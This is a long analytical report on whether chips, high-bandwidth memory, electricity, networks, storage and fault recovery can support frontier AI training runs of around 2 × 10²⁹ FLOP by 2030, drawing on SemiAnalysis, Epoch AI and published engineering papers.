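AI chip designers will soon have fewer phone makers to outbid for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) point out that all the main families of AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process in 2026. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory for them.

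TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, so it can't just install more machines. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. Both would be in time for a training run in 2030, but they will add little to supply before 2028.

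Further ahead, the limit may be the machines that print the finest circuits, as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues in an interview summarised in *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2ooks, 2026). ASML, the Dutch company that builds them, makes about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030. Making a gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so 100 would be enough for about 29 gigawatts. That is more than one training run needs, but makers of memory and phone chips want the same machines.

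### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Manufacturers make both from the same supply of wafers, so every extra wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for ordinary memory.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio will rise to nearly four with the HBM4 generation. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. At a ratio of three, the same wafer area could have produced about 860 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

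New generations of HBM make the memory shortage worse. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that, according to Samsung, these generations need larger pieces of silicon and more layers of metal wiring. Each new AI chip also tends to carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has twice as much as its H200, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of what chip designers spent on components.

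All three manufacturers expect the shortage to last:

- Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4 it will make in 2027. It expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue into 2028.
- Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026).
- SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, as TechRadar's *Memory crisis could last until 2030 warns SK Hynix* (2026) reports. It has a $13 billion factory on the way, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) gives 2030 as the year it opens.

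Memory makers profit from high prices, so they have an incentive to tell investors that prices will stay high. Their customers' behaviour is better evidence. Long-term contracts cover 60–70% of Samsung's capacity and more than half of what SK Hynix plans for 2027 and 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Some observers expect a glut of memory instead of a shortage. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears that memory makers will build too much, and experts quoted in the South Korean press expect a surge in supply in 2029. Memory makers are also wary of overinvesting and causing another collapse in prices, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. A glut would help a developer planning a large run in 2030, unless it happened because AI companies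 had stopped buying.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most likely to grow too slowly. A Samsung executive said HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. If total DRAM production stayed the same, there would be about 1.5 times as much HBM. To supply 1.9 times as much, manufacturers would also have to increase total DRAM production by about a quarter. Otherwise, chip designers would have to use less memory for each unit of computing.

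If sales of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory wafers this freed could provide only about a quarter more HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that such a fall would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but that figure counts bits of ordinary memory, and HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit. Ordinary memory had also become so expensive by March 2026 that it was about as profitable as HBM, so manufacturers had little reason to switch production to HBM.

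### Electricity

Electricity has not become the main constraint so far. Chiam and colleagues describe data-centre power as an earlier problem of the AI boom and chips as the current one.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites above 800 megawatts in November 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 megawatts, xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene has 824. Colossus 2 led the list in September and still has the most computing power. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20–40%. They are estimates from satellite images and permits, and about one in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

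The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That is within the range Epoch AI forecast for a single site but about half the lowest estimate in the EPRI paper, so a developer would probably have to join several sites for one training run.

In 2024 Epoch AI thought expanding the grid would be harder than building power plants. A new American power plant waited about five years for a connection, a transmission line took about ten years to complete, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. But developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years and put them next to the data centre. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to do this and run their own power supply off the grid.

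AI developers can afford to pay extra for electricity because it is cheap compared with chips. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. A year's electricity for those chips costs about $760 at the price data centres were then paying, so a developer would much rather pay double for power than leave the chips idle.

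More money won't remove every obstacle to supplying electricity. Gas plants need pipelines, which the head of America's largest utility considers a potential bottleneck, and the largest cloud companies have promised to become carbon neutral by 2030, which may limit their use of gas. Existing power plants have little electricity to spare, and deals to buy it can meet opposition. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Still, the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, so adding a few gigawatts for one training run would not be unusual.

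### Announced and actual data centres

Announcements suggest there will be far more capacity than anyone needs for the 2030 run. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), a rough public count, lists 55 American campuses of at least one gigawatt each. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, all due in 2027 or 2028, total only 9.1 gigawatts.

Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Keenable counts every campus at its final size, which it may not reach for many years, and includes projects that are only proposals. Epoch AI includes a site only once construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. A company can announce a campus before it has the chips, the power or a customer, and it loses little if the later phases are never built.

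The largest projects have mostly kept to schedule once construction was well under way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the current estimate is about 1.5 million. The developer of the Abilene site aimed for 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. The site has about 1.15 gigawatts, which is 824 megawatts plus 40% for overheads.

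The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, one site would have 24 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. Current plans fall short of this trend, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana expected to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028 rather than about 5.4 million. It's late to start another site that size for 2028, though companies could still put more or better chips into those they are building.

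At 35% utilisation, Hyperion could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, 60 times the size of Grok 4's. Staying on the trend of fourfold growth a year would require a run 90 times the size of Grok 4's by 2028. One site would therefore be nearly enough in 2028, but not in 2030.

### Money and lead times

*AI in 2030* estimates that the necessary cluster would cost about $200 billion. Chip prices lead to a similar figure if newer chips are used and continue to improve. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, 24 million H100s would cost $624 billion. The same computing power in GB300s would cost about $270 billion. If computing power per dollar improved by 49% a year for two more years, that would fall to $120 billion, not including servers, networks and buildings.

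The developer could use such a cluster for several years, so the run would cost much less than $200 billion, but someone has to pay for the cluster in advance. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because the revenues of leading AI companies have been tripling each year, a rate that would take them past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone.

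Growth might slow even if funding doesn't run out. In another article, Epoch AI argues that larger investments take longer to produce results. Investors don't know what a much larger cluster will earn, so they expand in steps and wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how long they wait.

| Developer's investment in computing | Main task | Wait |
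|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Expand a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds a delay of about a year. These delays accumulate because each step can start only after the one before. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

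The argument applies to a company's total stock of computing, so a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that stock. Epoch AI is unsure how large the effect is, and says each tenfold increase might add only four months to the wait. Companies can shorten the wait by getting permits early or building faster, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

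Events since then give the argument mixed support. AI companies have been less cautious than it assumes. They are signing memory contracts years in advance, and Hyperion, which Epoch AI once expected in late 2029 or 2030, is now due in 2028. Their suppliers have behaved much more as predicted. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, and the factories it is adding now will open in 2027 and 2028.

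The expansion also depends on a small number of buyers. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes a market analyst who warns that a slowdown among the largest buyers would quickly hurt chipmakers, whether it resulted from funding costs or from AI companies choosing to develop new models more slowly.

### Higher prices or later training runs

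HBM and 3-nanometre wafers are currently in the tightest supply. Epoch AI considers HBM the tighter of the two but expects advanced wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years, while Chiam and colleagues rank wafers first and memory second. The case for HBM is slightly stronger, because AI companies already buy nearly all of it and any increase has to come from new production, whereas they can still buy wafers that would otherwise go to phone makers.

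So far, the largest AI sites have kept growing on schedule, and the shortage has mostly raised prices and left less supply for everyone else. In early 2026, rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

A developer can also protect its largest training run by serving fewer customers or running fewer experiments, since the run needs only a small part of the world's chips. But serving fewer customers can reduce revenue. Chiam and colleagues think Anthropic would have earned even more in February 2026 with more computing.

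Securing enough computing for a training run also becomes harder as runs grow. If the world's AI computing keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will reach 30 times its mid-2025 level in the second half of 2029. If growth slows to 1.9-fold a year after the end of 2026, it would reach that level in spring 2030, and if growth slows to 1.5-fold, in 2032. A memory shortage that lasts until 2030 could therefore delay a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by between a few months and almost three years, and by longer if developers keep most of their chips for customers and experiments.

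## Whether networks can join enough chips for one training run

A developer with enough chips and electricity still has to make the chips work together on a single model. Each training step starts from weights that depend on the whole previous batch, so the chips have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Adding chips to a run reduces the arithmetic each chip does per step faster than it reduces the data each chip has to send, so eventually the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

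### Dividing the work

Engineers can divide a training step by data, by layer or within a layer, and large runs combine all three.

Data parallelism splits each batch among groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. When the groups exchange gradients in a large cluster, each group receives about two numbers per weight, one as the groups sum the gradients and one as they share the totals.

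Dividing by layer (pipeline parallelism) is the assembly-line arrangement that DeepSeek used. It sends little data, but the idle gaps can be long. With P groups of chips and a batch cut into m slices, the simplest schedule has

**idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)**

Eight groups of chips working on eight slices sit idle 47% of the time, and using 32 slices reduces that to 18%. But with thinner slices, each chip must fetch the same weights from memory more often. A newer schedule fills the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs roughly twice the memory.

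Tensor parallelism splits each grid of weights within a layer among several chips. Each chip then has only part of every answer, so the chips must add their partial results after every one or two multiplications. Engineers normally keep this traffic on the fast links inside a server or rack.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives formulas for the traffic. The table applies them to Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 4,096 GPUs. Its developers used 64 copies of the model, split each copy into eight groups of layers, and split each layer among eight GPUs. The figures are approximate and assume 16-bit numbers.

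| Division | What a chip receives | How often | Data per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients | Once per step | 11 gigabytes |
| By layer | Results from the neighbouring layers | Once per slice in each direction | Under 0.5 gigabytes |
| Within a layer | Partial results | Several times per layer and slice | About 60 gigabytes |

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, also sends tokens between chips that hold different experts.

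Combining the three methods keeps traffic down because the number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the total traffic is the sum of what each method generates. Doubling all three splits gives eight times as many chips for roughly twice the total traffic. With data parallelism alone, a developer would have to move about eight times as many gradients to use that many chips.

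### Where moving data outweighs arithmetic

Researchers can't get a few million GPUs to test how far a single training run can scale, so Erdil, then at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator. For a training run of a given size, it estimates the model's shape and batch size from published scaling laws. It then searches the possible ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They set the limit of efficient training at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

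| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100s with all delays cut tenfold | 10²⁹ |
| H100s with server-speed links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100s with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

These figures are for models that use all their weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models on ordinary H100 servers, the limit is 7 × 10²⁸.

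The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its bandwidth. An H100 server does about 3.2 times as many operations per second as an A100 server, but has only twice the network bandwidth and a little over twice the memory bandwidth. The H100 therefore needs larger pieces of work to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the work of training a given model can be divided into fewer pieces of that size. The H100 is still the better chip for any run that both can handle efficiently, because a developer needs far fewer H100s than A100s.

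Grok 4's training run was about 40 times smaller than the H100 limit. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach the limit in early 2028, and the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP forecast for 2030 would be ten times the limit. But the limit assumes a three-month run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the limit rises with the square of the training time, because a longer run allows a larger model and a larger model can keep more chips busy. A nine-month run would raise the H100 limit about ninefold, to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is almost enough for the 2030 run even without better links.

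A training run can go past the limit, but each unit of computing then costs more. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips might run at half the utilisation, which still gives four times the computing. The simulator leaves out hardware failures and assumes that a mixture-of-experts model spreads its tokens evenly among its experts, so real clusters may lose efficiency at a smaller scale than it predicts.

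### How large a batch can be

The estimate depends most on batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its weights. Larger batches give each chip more work between exchanges of data with other chips. But developers use each batch as a sample to estimate the best direction for changing the weights, and once that estimate is precise, more tokens add little. Researchers use the term "critical batch size" for the point where returns fall off.

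The critical batch size seems to grow as models improve, because a better model makes subtler errors and takes more data to correct. Nobody knows how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the cube root of the number of weights. If it instead follows a faster rule that DeepSeek published in 2024, the limit on efficient training runs rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they consider this rather optimistic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses another published rule and gets about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

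Three plausible rules therefore give limits that differ by five orders of magnitude. The study shows convincingly that data movement will matter for runs not much larger than today's, but it is weak evidence that growth will stop at the exact threshold it gives. Epoch AI suspects that leading developers have measured the critical batch size but not published the results.

### The latency limit

Sending a message between chips and starting a calculation on a GPU both involve a delay, called latency, however little data is involved. Adding chips can overcome the limit set by low bandwidth but not the one set by latency, because a model's layers have to run in order and each training step has to wait for the previous one.

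Epoch AI works through an example with a model of 120 layers. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds of them in the backward pass, and each round has a minimum delay of about 9 microseconds. A step therefore takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. A common rule for using computing efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so the limit is

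**4 × layers × delay × (20 × weights ÷ batch size) ≤ training time**

With batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights. Training it would take two billion steps and about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 assumes a nine-month training run and larger batches, but also longer delays when messages travel between servers. It puts the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the size of the run it forecasts for 2030. Money may run out before training runs reach that limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

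Latency would be hard to reduce if runs ever got that large. It has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of AI hardware. Connecting servers more directly would help, as would larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. Developers have published little on how much worse a shallower model would be.

### Faster links within a rack

The simulated H100 servers each join only eight GPUs by fast links, while Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72. Each GPU in the rack can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive as much at the same time, which adds up to about 65 terabytes per second in each direction across the rack. An H100's links carry half as much as those of a GPU in the rack, and an ordinary 400-gigabit network card carries one-eighteenth as much, or 50 gigabytes per second.

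A developer can therefore split a layer among 72 chips without using the slower network. In the simulator, connecting all chips at server speed raised the limit to 20 times that of ordinary H100s. A single rack connects far fewer chips at that speed, and newer chips also calculate faster, which offsets part of the gain.

Some companies want to replace copper connections with optical ones. Ding and Diep (2025), engineers at Celestial AI, describe their company's optical switch, which connects 16 accelerators at a total of 115 terabits per second. Each accelerator gets about 900 gigabytes per second, no faster than the GB200's links. Their simulations suggest energy savings of 60–90% on heavy data exchanges in training, but these are a vendor's estimates for its own product.

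### Training across several sites

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could need around 7 gigawatts including cooling, so a developer would probably have to spread it over about three sites as large as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is planned to reach 2.3 gigawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, part of the Project Rainier cluster it built for Anthropic, has less than half of Fairwater's planned capacity.

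The usual approach is to give each site a copy of the model and exchange gradients between sites. A model with a trillion weights has 2 terabytes of 16-bit gradients. The table shows how much longer a 20-second training step, about the length of DeepSeek-V3's, would take if two sites stopped computing during each exchange.

| Link between the sites | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Added to a 20-second step |
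|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 80% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 8% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 0.8% |

Chips can send some gradients while they are still calculating others, so the real loss can be smaller. With more than two sites, each one has to receive up to twice as much data. Distance adds little delay. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives 43 milliseconds as the time light takes to travel through fibre from one American coast to the other and back.

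Larger runs need faster networks because the model grows while the steps get shorter. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion weights. If each batch had 60 million tokens, the run would need 14 million steps, and finishing in nine months would leave 1.7 seconds for each. Even with only two sites, exchanging 8-bit gradients at 100 terabits per second would take 3.3 seconds per step, longer than the step itself could last. At 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second, the exchange would take a third of a second.

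Links that fast look achievable. Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, assume 1 petabit per second between distant regions and 5 between campuses in the same region. A pair of fibres typically carries 20 to 60 terabits per second, so 1 petabit per second takes 17 to 50 pairs. Most of the cost is permits and digging, so a company that is already digging can lay hundreds of extra pairs fairly cheaply. Epoch AI expects 4 to 20 petabits per second to be possible between sites by 2030, and considers electricity a much bigger obstacle.

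Google has trained individual models across several data centres since Gemini 1 Ultra. Its sites around Omaha are about 15 miles apart, and another is 50 miles away in Lincoln. Microsoft is attempting this over much longer distances. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated fibre network connected the Wisconsin campus with a second Fairwater site in Atlanta, so that both could work on the same training run.

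Even with fast links, chips must wait for the slowest one. If one chip runs 10% slower than the rest, it slows every step by 10%. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run whose utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as a few chips slowed down, and recovered after engineers removed those chips. Patel and colleagues expected developers to exchange gradients often within a campus and less often between distant regions, where delays are longer.

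### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, takes this much further. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. This works much better than averaging the weights themselves. Every site then continues from the new shared model.

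Sites that exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step need a hundredth of the bandwidth on average. In the example with a trillion weights, a 1-terabit link would be busy for 16 seconds out of every 2,000, so even pausing training completely during each exchange would add less than 1% to the training time. A later version of the method sends the model in fragments, which also avoids bursts of traffic.

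Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the newest version, which lets fast sites keep training without waiting for slow or broken ones. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In the main tests, this method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. The table gives average test scores for models trained without hardware failures.

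| Model | Ordinary training: text / images | Decoupled DiLoCo: text / images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 / 58.7 | 69.8 / 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion weights used per token, 170 billion tokens | 68.4 / 54.9 | 67.9 / 55.1 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Results were also similar for a model with 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the method kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without the failed chips.

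Quality can suffer if the central program accepts updates from a single site without waiting for others. In a test on chips of different speeds, this lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 25.7, and a short waiting period brought it back to 37.0. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that if sites ignore a failed exchange in the original method, their copies of the model may drift apart and make training unstable. Exchanges can also interfere with other work when training and customers share the same equipment. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) tries to solve this by choosing when each exchange runs.

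These tests were tiny by frontier standards. Training a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger model, with 12 billion weights, trained across four American regions over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. It matched the quality of a model trained in one data centre. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites successful training runs for models of up to 10 billion weights with up to 500 times less communication, but notes that few researchers have checked how these models perform after fine-tuning.

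Some evidence suggests that DiLoCo will work for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes experiments in which it became more effective as models grew, and sometimes beat ordinary training. But a trend among small models is limited evidence about a model a thousand times larger. Each site still needs a fast internal network, because DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model.

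### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning (RL) tolerates slow links better because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which sites can do independently. Each site can generate thousands of attempts, send the text and grades to the site that does the training, and occasionally receive new weights from it.

The text takes up little space. A billion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 4 gigabytes, which a 1-terabit-per-second link can carry in 0.03 seconds. Sending a trillion-weight model's new weights over that link takes 16 seconds, which is little more than 1% of the time if each round of attempts lasts 20 minutes. The same transfer would add 80% to a 20-second pre-training step. Sites can also keep generating text with the old weights while the new ones arrive.

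In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer can use many separate groups of chips in different places to generate attempts at tasks, because each group needs only enough chips to run the model. Chips that hold parts of the same copy still need fast links to each other, and the training site has the usual problems of a large cluster. If the groups use old weights for too long, their attempts reflect what an earlier version of the model would have done, and the current version learns less from them. As RL takes up more of the computing in a training run, developers can do more of the work without joining all their chips into one fast network.

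## Whether storage and fault recovery can keep up with larger runs

The more chips a run uses, the more often one breaks, so developers have to save their progress and restart quickly. The storage systems that hold the saved progress also hold the training data and deliver it to the chips, which is easier than handling the saves.

### Reading the training data

A frontier developer may collect hundreds or thousands of petabytes of raw web pages, images and video, according to Glenn Lockwood's *LLM training without a parallel file system* (2025). Lockwood was then working on one of the world's largest supercomputers at Microsoft. Engineers filter this material and turn it into tokens, which makes it 10 to 1,000 times smaller. They do this before training, on ordinary processors, because a server with eight H100s costs more than 22 times as much to rent as an ordinary 96-core server but isn't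 22 times as fast at this work.

The processed training data is small. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which take up about 60 terabytes at roughly 4 bytes each. If its 16,000 GPUs read all of it in 54 days, each would read 3.75 gigabytes, or 800 bytes per second. The whole cluster would read 13 megabytes per second, about as much as a good home internet connection can deliver.

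A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still need little storage or read bandwidth for its training data. At 20 tokens per weight, it would use about 820 trillion tokens, or 3.3 petabytes, and reading them over nine months would take about 140 megabytes per second. Images and video take up more space than text, but storage systems have plenty of room for them.

Delays matter more than volume, since one late batch of data can hold up every chip in a training step. Developers therefore copy the data to solid-state drives inside the GPU servers before training starts. Each server in Lockwood's example has 30 terabytes of these drives, so three servers could hold all of Llama's text. If a server breaks, its replacement can copy the data from another server.

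### Why checkpoints come in bursts

A checkpoint contains the weights and other working data. It takes up to about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding chips doesn't make the checkpoint larger, because all copies of the model are identical after each step and the developer has to save only one.

But the chips all save checkpoints at the same moment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the run, describes a storage system of 7,500 servers that could take in 2 terabytes per second steadily and 7 at its peak. The steady rate is about 150,000 times what the chips needed for reading text. Even so, checkpoints briefly saturated the system, with each GPU writing up to 4 gigabytes.

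Supercomputer operators traditionally handle such bursts with a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read and write them at once. These systems are expensive and complicated, and Lockwood says that most of the largest AI clusters he works on don't use them and instead save in stages.

1. After every step, the servers copy the model from GPU memory to their ordinary memory. A 500-gigabyte checkpoint takes about a second, and then the GPUs can go back to work.
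2. Roughly every tenth copy goes on to a solid-state drive in a neighbouring server, in case a server crashes. This takes about ten seconds, but training continues meanwhile.
3. About every ten minutes, the servers send a copy to shared storage, in case the whole cluster fails.

The shared storage has ten minutes to save each checkpoint, so a 500-gigabyte checkpoint requires a write speed of less than 1 gigabyte per second. Object storage, a simpler system that stores whole files and doesn't allow edits in place, can easily handle that.

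Frontier checkpoints can be much larger than 500 gigabytes. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP implies a model with 41 trillion weights, which could need 650 terabytes per checkpoint and a write speed of 1.1 terabytes per second. Lockwood cites a test in which Microsoft's hard-disk storage wrote more than 1 terabyte per second, so existing equipment can roughly reach even this speed.

Some operators still prefer fast shared storage. Lynn describes a second cluster, with 13,112 GPUs, that has 50 petabytes of drives inside its servers and 16.5 petabytes of shared storage. Customers keep their data in the shared storage and can use it as ordinary files, so the operator is paying partly for convenience.

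### How often to save

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The overall rate works out to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, which would hardly matter in a small cluster.

If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 will have one about every 30 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Meta engineers, gives an interval of 18 minutes, although the rate they measured on about 32,000 GPUs would scale to one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000.

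A developer who saves too often wastes time on saving, and one who saves too rarely has to repeat more work after a failure. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so

**share of time lost = save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)**

This is smallest when

**interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)**

If a failure occurs every 30 minutes and each save stops the chips for one minute, the best interval between saves is 7.7 minutes. Saving takes up 13% of the time and repeating lost work another 13%, for a total loss of 26%. If a save takes five seconds, the best interval is 2.2 minutes and the loss falls to about 7%.

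The table extends this to other clusters, assuming Llama 3's failure rate. The last column shows the additional loss if every restart takes ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give that figure for 100,000 GPUs, and smaller clusters restart faster.

| Chips | Time between failures | Lost with one-minute saves | Lost with five-second saves | Added by ten-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10% | 3% | 5% |
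| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 26% | 7% | 33% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 82% | 24% | No progress |

Engineers have largely solved the problem of slow saves. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, saved after every step on up to 16,384 GPUs, and each save paused training for only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for ordinary saves. Their software sends the data over otherwise idle connections and keeps backups on machines that are unlikely to fail together. With a save time of 0.04 seconds, the share of time lost at 100,000 chips falls below 1%, and restarting becomes the main source of delay.

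### Training on without the failed chips

Salpekar and colleagues measured the delays that make up the ten minutes. Finding replacement GPUs can take up to five minutes, although keeping spares ready avoids most of this delay. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A cluster that stops for ten minutes out of every 18 trains only 44% of the time.

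ByteDance keeps tested spare machines running, four for a job on 1,024 machines. It also removes suspect machines before it knows exactly which are faulty, and may take out a group of eight when only one or two are broken, because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

Google can replace a broken part of a training cluster by rerouting its optical connections. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters of 9,216 chips in blocks of 64, connected by optical switches that redirect light with tiny movable mirrors. When a cluster runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, 16 blocks are left as spares, and the switches can connect any of them in place of a broken one.

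Developers save more time if the healthy chips keep training during the repair. Meta split 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 continue with less data per step. The repaired group copies the latest weights from a healthy group and contributes zeros instead of gradients for one step, so it finishes that step with the same weights as the others. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that training would stop for three minutes instead of ten and run at eleven-twelfths of normal speed for the other seven. By their calculation, this would raise productive time from 44% to 80%.

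The calculation assumes stalls totaling three minutes, but the stalls were longer in the single test it rests on. When one group was shut down, training stopped for about three minutes, and it stopped for another 100 seconds when the group returned. The three-minute total seems to assume that two software fixes work. One fix concerns a system that smooths out sudden changes in electricity use, which added 45 seconds. The test had not been repeated. With the measured stalls, productive time would be about 72%.

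Google reports a faster method in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). After a local failure, its software reorganised the run in tens of seconds, and training continued at about 97% of normal speed until the missing chips returned. Smaller runs don't necessarily lose less time. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training on 6,144 GPUs was productive only 77% of the time, or 92% after fixes.

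| Run | Chips | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several clusters of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
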